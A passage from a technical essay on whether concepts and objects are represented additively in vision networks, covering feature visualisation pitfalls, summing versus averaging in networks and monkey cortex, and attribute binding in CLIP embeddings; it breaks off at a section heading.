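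Adding two such CAVs can make the problem worse. Suppose the CAVs for "horse" and "cow" each consist of 0.62 of a shared "grass" direction and 0.78 of a direction for the animal, with all three directions at right angles to each other. The sum contains 1.24 of grass but only 0.78 of each animal, so grass, the smaller component of each CAV, becomes the largest component of the sum. If the image has limited room, a picture of an empty field becomes a plausible result. Such a picture would be weak evidence about whether the network's own representations of horses and cows add.

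However, the CAVs encode more than background. Moving activations along the "dog" CAV raised the scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared to about 50% for most unrelated classes.

Single units can cause a similar problem even when no probes are trained. Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, like the unit in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and cars. If an experimenter labels that unit "cat", adds a unit for wheels, and gets an image of a cat and a car, the first unit alone might account for both. An image of two things is evidence of addition only if neither target produces both on its own.

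It's also easy to label a unit too narrowly. One optimised image for another unit seemed to show the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues added a term that rewards differences between images in a set, some of the results had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. The unit also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. An experimenter who expected a dog's head in a two-unit image could see fur and wrongly conclude that the unit's concept was missing. The added term can also mislead by introducing unrelated objects, such as eyes.

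Even high activations for both concepts don't guarantee that an image shows both. Bladon and Bent found that plain maximisation tended to activate many brain regions at once, so they subtracted the average activation of all the other regions. The image for the visual region V3 still activated the neighbouring region V4 more strongly, at 0.251 compared to 0.179 for V3. An image optimised for both regions could therefore have activated both strongly without containing anything specific to V4.

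### How far to trust the pictures

Even a clear picture of both concepts may not show how the network handles photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed this by building networks with misleading visualisations. In one network, they added a unit to InceptionV1 that copies the "feather" unit when the input is a photograph and a "donut" unit when the input is an optimised image. A small classifier, 99.49% accurate, distinguishes the two kinds of input and suppresses one of the signals. The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. They did the same for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

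Their second method needs no classifier and relies on optimised images usually activating units far more strongly than photographs do. They added components to a ResNet-50 layer that output zero for natural images and become active only at unusually high activations. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, but the network's accuracy did not change. The gap in activation between optimised images and photographs can be large. Bladon and Bent's optimised face image had a predicted activation of 0.339 in the face region, about four times the 0.080 of a real face photograph. If concepts interact only at such extreme activations, an optimised image could show an interaction that never occurs in photographs. An interaction that does occur in photographs could also be missing from an optimised image.

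Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a donut switch, and Geirhos and colleagues present these networks as a proof of concept. They therefore also tested an unmodified InceptionV1, comparing the activations of optimised images and photographs for each class at every layer. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0. For example, photographs of cats were about as similar to visualisations of "cat" as to photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

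This test covered one visualisation method and only the last layer's units. Differences in early layers might reflect harmless details, such as unusual colours. But the mismatch extended to middle layers that respond to parts of objects, where one would expect a good picture of a cat to produce activations similar to those from a photograph of one.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what any method of this kind can guarantee. A user who knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and knows both values, can guess the midpoint for any new image and be wrong by at most half the range. No rule is guaranteed to do better, even if the user knows that the unit's function is a neural network, is piecewise linear or always increases with each input. The user also cannot reliably tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest value.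 The exceptions are very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line in one variable. A guarantee that the function changes slowly also helps the user tell which value is closer.

Two functions of two concepts illustrate why this matters for additivity. Let a and b each range from 0 to 1, and compare

h₁ = (a + b)/2 and h₂ = ab.

h₁ and h₂ both reach their maximum of 1 when both concepts are fully present, and both are 0 when neither is. Optimisation would therefore give the same picture and the same peak activation for each. But an image with only A scores 0.5 on h₁ and 0 on h₂, and the interaction term is 0 for h₁ and 1 for h₂. A picture that shows both concepts is therefore not enough to determine whether a unit adds them or responds only to the combination.

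The proofs concern the worst case, so they don't show that visualisations of real networks are usually uninformative. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested how much people learn from visualisations in practice. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit and two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The study tested 323 people recruited online, as well as its two first authors.

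Participants chose correctly 60% of the time without any reference images, compared to 50% for guessing. They reached 67% or 68% with optimised images, and 66% or 67% with photographs that strongly activated the unit or other kinds of reference. The optimised images helped a little, but no more than the photographs did. The task may understate the value of optimised images, since a person could recognise "cat" in a visualisation and still misjudge which patch matters most. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which ran a similar test with 191 people, found that the patch often landed on the background and made the task trivial. This might also explain how people without references beat chance. The task involved only one unit at a time, and there is no reason to expect that people would read two units from a single picture more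 easily.

### Controls for a fair test

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore rather than confirm, and combining it with other evidence such as dataset photographs. A test of whether two directions add is confirmatory, so it needs controls for each of the problems above.

First, the images used to train the CAVs should show A alone, B alone, both and neither equally often, against varied backgrounds and in varied positions. Nicolson and colleagues advise checking the similarity between related CAVs and training them at several layers. They looked for pairs of CAVs in different layers where adding either one had the same effect on the network. For "striped" in ResNet-50, they found no such pair, even when they optimised the second vector to match the first. A result for u + v in one layer may therefore not hold in the next.

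Next, the experimenter should optimise each direction alone, with the same prior, number of steps and set of random starts as for the pair. These runs show whether each concept is recognisable, whether either direction already produces both concepts, and how high each activation can go. The experimenter can then use the peak activations to put the two directions on a similar scale. They should run both the plain sum and the cosine version and report the results separately, with the activations along u and v for every image. If only the cosine version shows both concepts, its preference for balance may be the reason. Replacing v with a random direction of the same length would show how often a second object appears by chance.

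The most useful comparison is with a direction trained on photographs that really contain both concepts. Together with the single-concept runs, it helps separate a failure of addition from a failure of the search:

| Image for u alone | Image for u + v | Image for the direction trained on both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A and B | A and B | The result supports the image claim |
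| A | A | A and B | The search can produce both, so the problem lies in the sum: scale, entanglement or interaction |
| A | A | A | The search or the prior may be unable to produce both, so the test is inconclusive |
| A and B | A and B | A and B | The direction u already carries both, so the test says nothing about addition |

The table assumes that v alone gives a recognisable B and no A. Repeating the runs with a weak and a strong prior would show whether the outcome depends on the generator. Raters who don't know the targets should judge the images. The experimenter can also compare the network's activations for the u + v images, layer by layer, with its activations for photographs that contain both concepts. If these activations differ as much as those for the visualisations and photographs of cats did, the image may show both concepts but still be a poor guide to how the network processes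 them together.

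## Whether the activation of a two-object image is the sum of its parts

An experimenter can also test additivity without optimising an image. They run a picture of an elephant, a picture of a ball and a picture of both through the network, then compare the activation for the third picture with the sum of the activations for the first two. This tests the activation claim directly on ordinary images, so image priors and failed searches don't affect the result. The remaining difficulty is measuring how well the activation for the third picture matches the sum.

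### An elephant and a pink ball

Klindt and colleagues base their test on Smolensky's definition from 1990. Let Ψ be a function that turns a proposition, such as "there is an elephant", into a vector of activations. Ψ represents conjunctions by superposition if and only if

Ψ(p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ …) = Ψ(p₁) + Ψ(p₂) + …,

where ∧ means "and". In the test, Ψ has two stages: a generator g turns the description into an image, and the network f turns the image into activations. The definition is strict. It allows no scaling factor and no baseline, so an empty scene should produce an activation of zero.

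Klindt and colleagues tested whether activations add in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They prompted GPT-4 for images of an elephant, a pink ball, and an elephant with a pink ball. They added the activations for the first two images, plotted the sum against the activation for the third, with one dot per dimension, and computed the cosine similarity. They then did the same with photographs of a dog, a cat, and the same animals together. They conclude that additivity holds even for natural images, and offer a theorem about trained classifiers as an explanation.

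They report that ten further examples, which they don't show, support the finding. As a baseline, they used the cosine similarity between f(A) and f(B), the activations for the two single objects. The match between f(A) + f(B) and f(AB) was significantly better than the baseline in activation space (p < 10⁻⁵), but not when they used raw pixel values instead of activations (p ≈ 0.88). So the match in activation space doesn't simply carry over from the pixels.

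However, this baseline is easy to beat. The vector f(A) + f(B) always lies between f(A) and f(B), so it makes a smaller angle with f(A) than f(B) does. A network that did not respond to the ball, so that f(AB) = f(A), would therefore beat the baseline for every pair whose activations point in different directions. If f(A) and f(B) are equally long and at right angles, the baseline is 0 and this network scores 0.71.

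Pixels probably fail the test because the elephant has a different position or pose in each picture. A network that recognised the elephant in both pictures but missed the ball would also pass in activation space and fail in pixel space, so the pixel result doesn't rule this out. ViT-B/16 may well recognise the ball too, but the p-values can't show that it does.

### What cosine similarity hides

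Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so the sum f(A) + f(B) and the average, which is half the sum, always get the same score. A high score is therefore equally good evidence for summing and for averaging.

A shared baseline causes a different problem. Suppose f(A) = (2, 0, 10) and f(B) = (0, 2, 10), where the third unit has an activation of 10 even for an empty scene. The sum is (2, 2, 20), and almost any activation for the pair will point in nearly the same direction:

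| What the network does with the pair | f(AB) | Cosine with f(A) + f(B) | Cosine after subtracting the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two objects | (2, 2, 10) | 0.991 | 1.00 |
| Averages them | (1, 1, 10) | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Ignores B | (2, 0, 10) | 0.990 | 0.71 |
| Adds them, with an interaction of 1 in unit 3 | (2, 2, 11) | 0.994 | 0.94 |

Before the baseline is subtracted, the network that adds the objects scores lower than the one that averages them and the one with an interaction, and less than 0.001 higher than the one that ignores B. Subtracting the baseline from all three activations distinguishes the adding network from the one with an interaction and the one that ignores B, but the adding and averaging networks get the same score.

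The lengths of the activation vectors can also rule out strict additivity. Vision transformers usually end with a step that rescales the activation vector to a roughly fixed length. If f(A), f(B) and f(AB) all have the same length, f(AB) can equal f(A) + f(B) only if f(A) and f(B) are 120 degrees apart, which would be surprising for photographs of two pets. After such a step, a test can at best show that f(AB) points in the same direction as f(A) + f(B). Klindt and colleagues don't say which layer they used, so we don't know whether this applies to their test.

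### Averaging in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have studied the difference between summing and averaging for longer, mainly in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition in the monkey brain. If a neuron responds strongly to A and weakly to B, adding B to the scene should raise its response slightly under summing but lower it a lot under averaging. *Multiple object response normalization in monkey inferotemporal cortex* (Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo, 2005) found that the response to a pair was close to the average of the responses to each object alone. The match was almost perfect when many neurons were pooled, and shifts in the monkey's attention could not fully explain the averaging.

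The usual explanation is divisive normalisation. As *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* describes it, a neuron's response is its excitatory input divided by a factor that reflects the activity of nearby neurons. In a simple version, each object supplies an input d and adds 1 to the divisor, which also contains a constant σ:

R(A) = d_A / (σ + 1)

R(AB) = (d_A + d_B) / (σ + 2).

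The response to the pair is then (σ + 1)/(σ + 2) times the sum of the single responses. When σ is zero, this fraction is 1/2, so the response is the average of the single responses. As σ becomes very large, the fraction approaches 1 and the response approaches their sum. A network could fall anywhere between averaging and summing.

Averaging isn't universal in the cortex either. Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, recorded from cells in regions that specialise in faces and bodies. A cell might respond as if only one of the objects were present, or give a weighted average of its responses to each, depending on the objects' categories, positions and relative contrast. A normalisation model accounts for all these cases if neighbouring neurons prefer the same category.

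The spacing of the parts also matters. In *Responses to Compound Objects in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, Sripati and Olson (2010) found that when the parts were discrete, IT neurons' response to the whole equalled the sum of their responses to the parts. They question the common view that these neurons respond only to particular combinations of parts, because earlier experiments used parts that touched or merged, which may have created new visual features at the joins. Additivity could therefore differ between a photograph of a dog leaning on a cat and one in which they sit apart.

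### Summing and averaging in networks

*Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (Tripp, 2016) is an early comparison between IT and artificial networks. It used two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16. Tripp placed four images above the centre of a grey background and four others below it, and showed the networks each image alone and all 16 pairs of one upper and one lower image. He then plotted each unit's response to a pair against the sum of its responses to the two single images. Perfect summing gives a line with a slope of 1, and perfect averaging gives a slope of 0.5.

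The IT responses that Tripp used for comparison lay close to the averaging line. In AlexNet's second-last layer, the responses of the 100 most responsive units were much more scattered and typically fell between the average and the sum. Randomly selected units showed a similar pattern. In the last three layers of both networks, the mean and the most common response also fell within that range.

*Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (Jacob, Pramod et al., 2021) measured the slope of VGG-16 units' responses to two or three objects together against the sum of their responses to each object alone. It excluded units that responded to objects at only some of the locations. A unit that responds only to the left half of an image would seem to add two objects perfectly if one of them were on the right, because that object would contribute nothing. In a late layer,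 the slope was 0.60 for two objects and 0.42 for three, compared to 0.50 and 0.33 for perfect averaging.

They also tested an untrained copy of VGG-16 with random weights and found a slope of exactly 0.5 for pairs, which is an example of the shared-baseline problem in a real network. The network's activations for any two natural images had a correlation of about 0.98, so A, B and the pair all produced nearly the same activation. The pair's activation was therefore about half the sum of the activations for A and B, even though the network wasn't averaging them in any useful sense.

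A smaller baseline could also distort the slopes of trained networks. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 with no object present, and each object adds 2. Its activation is then 12 for A, 12 for B and 14 for both, so the interaction term is 14 − 12 − 12 + 10 = 0 and the unit adds exactly. But the ratio of the pair's response to the sum of the single responses is 14/24, or about 0.58, which is close to the 0.5 that averaging would give. Tripp subtracted the response to a black image in a separate test of partly hidden shapes, but doesn't describe doing so for pairs.

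The three-object slope can roughly distinguish the two explanations. If we treat the slopes as simple ratios, a unit that adds would need a baseline four times as large as the effect of one object to give 0.60 for pairs. It would then give 7/15, or about 0.47, for three objects. Divisive normalisation gives 0.60 for pairs when σ is 0.5, and then 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43, for three objects. The measured 0.42 is closer to normalisation. VGG-16 has no built-in divisive normalisation, so training would have had to produce something similar through the weights. This is weak evidence, since it rests on two numbers from one layer, but it suggests that the baseline doesn't fully explain the slopes.

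An average slope can also hide large differences between units. *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain* (Mocz, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 late layers from five networks with brain scans of ten people, using pairs of bicycles, couches, guitars and shoes. The scans covered the lateral occipital cortex, a human counterpart of IT, in small volumes called voxels. The average slope was 0.573 for the most reliable voxels, and 8 of the 15 network layers had slopes that didn't differ significantly from it. But about 75% of the voxels had individual slopes between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with 5–35% of the units in each network layer. A layer's slope could therefore be near 0.5 even though most of its units didn't average their responses to the two objects.

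Part of this contrast may come from how the responses were measured. A voxel combines the activity of millions of neurons, and Zoccolan and colleagues found that pooling neurons makes averaging look more exact. A fairer comparison might pool network units in the same way.

Mocz and colleagues also correlated the whole activation pattern for each pair with the average of the two single patterns. The correlation was above 0.8 in every layer, but in all except the last sampled layer of ResNet-50 it was lower than in the brain data after correction for noise in the scans. They interpret this as a failure of averaging, but it is also evidence against summing, because correlation, like cosine similarity, gives the same score to an average and a sum. Some of the response to a pair must depend on the combination, or on changes that differ from unit to unit. Mocz and colleagues point out that high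 correlations are unsurprising, since the pair contains the same visual features as the single objects.

They also tried unequal weights for the two objects, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%, and equal weights gave the best match. This is evidence against the network always ignoring the object in one position, a possibility the elephant test leaves open. It is weaker evidence against the network responding mainly to one object in each pair, sometimes the first and sometimes the second, because equal weights could still match best on average.

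In *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024) tested 32 networks, including vision transformers, the type of network in the elephant test. They found "object normalization" in every architecture, whether the networks had trained on objects, scenes or faces. This suggests that the transformer's activations for pairs might also be closer to an average than to a sum. However, they count an effect as present whenever its score is positive. If the score is the slope itself, as their description of the experiment suggests, even a network that sums perfectly would count as showing normalisation.

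### A third sphere

Repeated objects distinguish summing from averaging more clearly. If every sphere contributes the same vector, a third sphere adds that vector again under summing but changes nothing under averaging, since the average of identical vectors is that same vector. Smolensky's definition gives no clear prediction here, because "there is a sphere and there is a sphere" means the same as "there is a sphere". Another proposition is needed to express how many spheres there are.

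Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, examined the change from two to three in 46 vision models. Their images showed dots, rendered spheres, raised fingers and handwritten digits, and only the first three involve repeated objects. For each type of image, they matched pictures of two with pictures of three that had similar activations and subtracted one activation from the other. They then measured the cosine between each difference and the average of the others.

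In all 46 models, the differences within each type of image pointed in a more consistent direction than those between random images. This is evidence against pure averaging, under which the third object should not change the activation, although three spheres also cover more of the image than two. The consistency was far from perfect, with an average cosine for spheres of 0.46 in a transformer trained on labelled images, 0.72 in a CLIP model and 0.77 in SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

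The direction was much less consistent between types of image. The direction for a third dot had an average cosine with the changes for a third sphere of 0.05 in the labelled-image transformer, 0.29 in CLIP and 0.54 in SigLIP. Across all models and pairs of image types, only 46.9% of the comparisons were above the random baseline. Sonthalia and colleagues take this as a sign that many models lack a general concept of "three". Additivity of objects would also predict this result. If a third dot adds a dot vector and a third sphere adds a sphere vector, there is no reason to expect the two changes to match. An abstract direction for "three" would be an addition to the sum of the objects.

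Sonthalia and colleagues distinguish directional linearity, in which a change always points the same way but can vary in size, from additive linearity, in which it is the same vector every time. Their cosine measure tests only directional linearity, so it doesn't show whether each new object contributes the same amount. A model could add a full sphere vector in one scene and a fifth of it in another, and still score 1. The matched pictures also come from different scenes, so the differences include changes in position and layout as well as the extra object.

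### A test that could separate the possibilities

A better test would start with four versions of the same scene: empty, with A, with B and with both. A fixed camera can produce them, as can software that pastes objects onto a background. Each object should have the same size, pose and position alone as in the pair. The experimenter can then subtract the baseline and fit two weights:

f(AB) − f(blank) ≈ α[f(A) − f(blank)] + β[f(B) − f(blank)].

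Weights of 1 and 1 mean that the objects add, and ½ and ½ mean that they average. If α is 1 and β is 0, the network ignores B. The first three networks in the table would give exactly these results. The fourth would give weights of 1 and 1 but leave 11% of the squared length of the left-hand side unexplained. When both weights are 1, the interaction term measures this remainder. The experimenter should report the remainder alongside the weights, because a network can have weights near 1 and still respond strongly to the combination. The weights are only reliable if A and B change the activations in clearly different directions, so two breeds of terrier would make a poor pair.

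The test needs many pairs of objects drawn at random, plus some pairs that normally appear together. Mocz and colleagues note that averaging in the brain does not hold for connected objects or for meaningful pairs such as a water jug and a cup. Results for unrelated objects may therefore not apply to scenes whose objects belong together.

The experiment also needs to vary the layout. When two objects are far apart, their activations may add because each object occupies its own patches, even if the network averages all the patches into one vector. Moving the objects closer together, until they touch and then overlap, would show how much of the additivity depends on the gap. When they overlap, the object in front hides part of the other. The experimenter can correct for this by showing the partly hidden object alone with the same part missing, although the cut edge may add a new feature.

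Changing the size and contrast of one object would show whether the weights stay the same or the more prominent object dominates the response, as it can in the face and body regions of the monkey brain. The experimenter should also run the same images through an untrained copy of the network. If its weights and unexplained share match those of the trained network, the additivity probably comes from the architecture and the layout of the images, and is weak evidence about learned concepts.

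## Colours, shapes and which attribute belongs to which object

An experimenter can photograph one object without another, but cannot photograph a colour without a shape. Tests of attributes therefore compare many combinations, such as red squares, red circles and blue squares, to work out what each attribute contributes. Most of these tests use embeddings, the vectors that models such as CLIP assign to a whole image or caption.

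### Splitting an embedding into attributes

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) calls a set of embeddings decomposable if each one is a sum of vectors, with one vector for each attribute value. For colours and shapes, this means

e(colour, shape) = m + v_colour + v_shape,

where m is the mean of all the embeddings. If every colour appears with every shape equally often, v_red is the average embedding of the red objects minus m, and the other vectors follow in the same way.

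In a model with three units and the four embeddings below, the mean embedding is (2, 2, 0.25). The red objects average (4, 2, 0.5), so v_red is (2, 0, 0.25) and v_blue is (−2, 0, −0.25). Similarly, v_square is (0, 2, 0.25) and v_circle is (0, −2, −0.25).

| | Embedding | Mean + colour + shape | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (4, 4, 1) | (4, 4, 0.75) | (0, 0, 0.25) |
| Red circle | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0.25) | (0, 0, −0.25) |
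| Blue square | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0.25) | (0, 0, −0.25) |
| Blue circle | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −0.25) | (0, 0, 0.25) |

With the blue circle as the baseline, the interaction term is (0, 0, 1). In a two-by-two grid, each residual is plus or minus a quarter of the interaction term.

The sums account for 99.2% of the variation in the four embeddings. But unit 3 is active only for red squares, so it identifies them perfectly. A high percentage therefore doesn't rule out an interaction that later layers could use.

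A stricter test leaves out one combination, estimates the attribute vectors from the others, and predicts the missing embedding. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to sentences, words and knowledge graphs. In the example, the prediction for the red square would be (4, 0, 0) + (0, 4, 0) − (0, 0, 0) = (4, 4, 0). This differs from the true embedding by the whole interaction term, which is four times the residual in the table.

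*Linear Spaces of Meanings* points out that arbitrary embeddings would not be decomposable. With six colours and six shapes, decomposability requires all 36 embeddings to lie within at most ten dimensions around their mean. However, *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) found that embeddings were roughly decomposable even before training when the attributes matched separate tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. For other attributes, the structure emerged during training. An untrained model is therefore a useful comparison here too, to check whether a good fit comes from learning.

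### Attribute vectors from photographs

Real photographs rarely form a complete grid. Some combinations have many pictures and others none, and the lighting, background and pose also vary. Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Not Only Text*, developed a method for such data that also allows for the shape of the embedding space. Researchers usually rescale CLIP embeddings to length 1, which puts them on a sphere, and the sum of two vectors on a sphere generally lies off it. The method maps the embeddings onto a flat space that touches the sphere at their mean μ, finds and adds the attribute vectors there, and maps the sum back:

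e(attribute, object) ≈ Exp_μ(v_attribute + v_object).

Exp_μ maps a vector from the flat space back onto the sphere. The version that uses this mapping classified combinations better than one that added vectors directly, so attributes may add more accurately in the flat space than in the original embedding space.

The supplement to *Not Only Text* compares these sums with ordinary CLIP, which labels a picture by finding the closest caption. On combinations with no training pictures, the sums raised accuracy from 45.7% to 55.9% for photographs of shoes, but lowered it from 45.3% to 36.1% for MIT-States, a collection of objects in various conditions, such as rusty buckets and mossy roots. Attribute vectors can therefore transfer to new combinations, but not equally well for all attributes. "Rusty" may change a bucket and a car in different ways, while a shoe's material may look more alike across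 styles.

The researchers also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to turn the sums into pictures. Increasing the weight of "burnt" made a pizza look more burnt. But "tiger" plus "horse" gave an embedding close to "zebra", and "dog" plus "forest" gave one close to "bear". The vector for "boat" also encoded water, so adding it to "desert" added water too, much as some CAVs also encoded grass.

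These results all concern one attribute and one object. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) builds on this method and also recognises blue squares without any examples of them, by taking "blue" and "square" from other combinations. The problem is harder when two coloured shapes are in the same image.

### Two scenes with the same sum

Compare a blue triangle beside a red square with a red triangle beside a blue square. If attributes simply add, the two scenes have the same embedding:

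(blue + triangle) + (red + square) = (red + triangle) + (blue + square).

The sum contains all four attributes but does not show which colour goes with which shape. Keeping track of these pairings is called binding, and *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that artificial models do it markedly worse than the brain. No classifier can recover the pairings from the sum, because both scenes produce the same vector. For example, if the four attribute vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the dot product of either scene with "blue + triangle" or "red + triangle" is 2.

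If "pink" added exactly the same vector to an elephant as to a ball, and an image's embedding were exactly the sum of its objects' vectors, an image of a pink elephant and a plain ball would have the same embedding as one of a plain elephant and a pink ball. A network that distinguishes these images must therefore depart at least slightly from the additivity that Klindt and colleagues propose.

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) distinguish concept recognition from object recognition. A model has concept recognition if it ranks every colour and shape in the scene above every absent one, and object recognition if it does the same for combinations such as "blue triangle". A pure sum of attributes can achieve concept recognition but not object recognition, and CLIP often shows this pattern when it matches images to captions. In *Do VLMs Have Bad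 Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) gave CLIP a picture of a green circle and a red square with the prompt "a green square". A heat map of the regions that contributed to the match highlighted both objects.

A network can keep track of which colour belongs to which shape by storing a separate vector for each patch of the image. If "blue" and "triangle" appear in one patch and "red" and "square" in another, the full list of vectors differs from that of a scene with a red triangle and a blue square, even if attributes add exactly within each patch. This distinction is lost when the network averages the patch vectors into one, or when one patch covers both objects.

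### Vectors for whole objects

Another solution is to add vectors for whole objects instead of attributes. "Blue triangle" plus "red square" can then differ from "red triangle" plus "blue square", provided that the vector for "blue triangle" isn't just the sum of the vectors for "blue" and "triangle". This keeps additivity between objects, the property tested in the previous section, but not within each object.

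Uselis and colleagues found evidence for vectors of this kind in CLIP and in DINOv2, a vision model without a text encoder. They used two-object scenes from three synthetic datasets. CLEVR has rendered solids in eight colours and three shapes, CLEVR-2D has flat versions of them, and PUG:SPARE has realistic renderings of eight animals in twelve colours. They estimated each object's vector by averaging the embeddings of the scenes that contain it. In a second version, they averaged separately for each of the object's two positions.

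For PUG:SPARE, the sum of two object vectors accounted for 75% of the variation in CLIP's image embeddings, or 84% when each object had a separate vector for each position. For an untrained network, it accounted for 47% and 53%. With separate vectors for each position, the sum was closest to an embedding of the correct pair of objects in 93% of cases for CLIP and 25% for the untrained network. PUG:SPARE has 7,392 scenes but only 96 different coloured animals, so a good fit doesn't come just from having a vector for each scene.

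They also edited scenes. To turn a red cube into a blue one, for example, they subtracted the vector for "red cube" from the scene's embedding and added the vector for "blue cube". The edit succeeded if the result was closest to an embedding of the intended scene. The main results cover scenes whose two objects have different colours and different shapes. An appendix also gives results for objects that share at least one attribute. For CLIP ViT-B/32, they were:

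| Dataset | Nothing shared, vectors from two-object scenes | Attribute shared, vectors from two-object scenes | Nothing shared, vectors from single objects | Attribute shared, vectors from single objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 100% | 38% | 97% | 8% |
| CLEVR-2D | 99% | 14% | 97% | 5% |
| Captions | 99% | 73% | 96% | 10% |

If whole objects added exactly, the red cube's vector would be the same whether the other object was red or green, and subtracting it would always remove only the cube. The drop when the objects share a colour is therefore evidence of an interaction between them. Uselis and colleagues suggest that shared attributes overlap in the embedding, so an edit to one object also affects the other.

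This could happen if, for example, one unit has an activation of 1 whenever anything in the scene is red, however many red things there are. Subtracting "red cube" from the activations for a red cube and a red sphere would lower this unit to 0, although the red sphere is still there. A weaker edit would leave some of the unit's activation in place, and Uselis and colleagues found that weaker edits often worked better when objects shared an attribute.

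A test on more natural images used 625 pictures made with the image generator Gemini Nano Banana 2. Each picture showed two patterned objects, such as a striped mug next to a floral backpack. There were five kinds of object and five patterns. The sum of two object vectors was closest to the correct picture 54% of the time, compared to 0.16% by chance. Edits reached the intended picture in 68% of cases.

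In another test, the options were the correct picture, one with the same attributes combined differently, and two random pictures. The sum picked the correct one 81% of the time. If embeddings contained only sums of attributes, the first two options would be indistinguishable and accuracy would be at most about 50%. The result suggests that embeddings contain some information about which attribute belongs to which object. However, if the averages included the tested picture, as the procedure suggests, its incidental details could explain part of the accuracy above 50%.

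### What whole-object vectors cost

Whole-object vectors solve the problem of identical sums, but a model needs many more of them than attribute vectors. Eight colours and three shapes need 11 attribute vectors or 24 object vectors. MIT-States has 360 conditions and objects in total, but 28,175 possible pairs. Three attributes with 50 values each need 150 attribute vectors or 125,000 object vectors. A 512-dimensional embedding can hold only 512 directions at right angles to each other, so most of the 125,000 object vectors would have to overlap.

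Generalisation is a bigger problem for independent object vectors. A model that has seen blue squares and red triangles can build an embedding for a blue triangle from attribute vectors, but not from independent object vectors. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) describes the same choice as one between a conjunctive code, which gives each combination its own representation and prevents interference, and a compositional code, which reuses parts and allows interference.

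CLIP's object vectors lie between these extremes. On PUG:SPARE, attribute vectors alone accounted for up to 71% of the variation in its image embeddings, compared to 84% for object vectors. The part specific to each object is therefore fairly small, but binding depends on it. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the attribute vectors from each image embedding and trained new linear classifiers on the remainder, accuracy fell from 94% to 5% for attributes but only from 96% to 85% for whole objects. Subtracting the object vectors reduced whole-object accuracy to 1%.

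In the untrained network, accuracy for whole objects was 71%, and subtracting the attribute vectors lowered it only to 66%. A non-linear network therefore produces some information about combinations even with random weights. Training made that information easier to recover, but its presence alone is weak evidence that CLIP learned to bind attributes to objects.

The researchers then asked whether CLIP builds its object vectors by a rule. They trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its colours and shapes, and tested them on objects missing from the training data. The predicted embeddings contained the right attributes 97% of the time for CLIP's images, but the right objects at most 17% of the time. Object accuracy was at most 10% for DINOv2 and 21% for CLIP's captions. Predictors based on decision trees did no better.

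Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's object vectors are largely specific to each combination of attributes. They suggest that this explains why a classifier trained on image embeddings can often recover objects, while CLIP fails to match the same images to the right captions. The image encoder and the text encoder may each have an arbitrary vector for "blue triangle", and nothing aligns their vectors for a combination that neither was trained on. They tested only certain kinds of predictor, so a simple rule that those predictors missed could still exist.

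They also showed that this drawback can be avoided. They trained new models with two encoders on artificial scenes, written as sequences of tokens, and tested them on unseen objects. With 400 possible objects, the models needed training on about half of them to recognise new ones reliably. With 125,000, training on 40% was enough for nearly perfect accuracy, while training on 30% gave results below chance. They also trained models directly on pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders and reached similar conclusions.

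In these models, the best description of the embeddings was a sum of attributes plus a product. Suppose that one unit assigns +1 to red and −1 to blue, and +1 to square and −1 to triangle. It multiplies the two numbers for each object and adds the results:

| Scene | First object | Second object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue triangle and red square | (−1) × (−1) = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 |
| Red triangle and blue square | 1 × (−1) = −1 | (−1) × 1 = −1 | −2 |

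This single unit distinguishes the two scenes that had identical sums. It also works for new combinations, because it uses only the numbers for each attribute. Uselis and colleagues found that a sum of attribute vectors failed at object recognition, and that adding products fixed this. The best-fitting version multiplied the vectors of all the attributes in the scene, with separate vectors for the first and second objects. For 50 colours and 50 shapes, that takes 300 vectors, compared with 2,500 for whole objects.

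Among about 500 trained models, the product best described those that were best at recognising unseen objects. It did not describe CLIP or DINOv2, whose predicted embeddings contained the right attributes but almost never the right objects.

The embeddings that bind best are therefore not purely additive within objects, though most of their information about individual attributes can be. This is compatible with *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) if its condition applies to recognising attributes and the product is used for binding. In such a model, a colour direction found by averaging would accurately show whether anything is blue, but not whether the triangle is blue.

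### Overlapping vectors and errors

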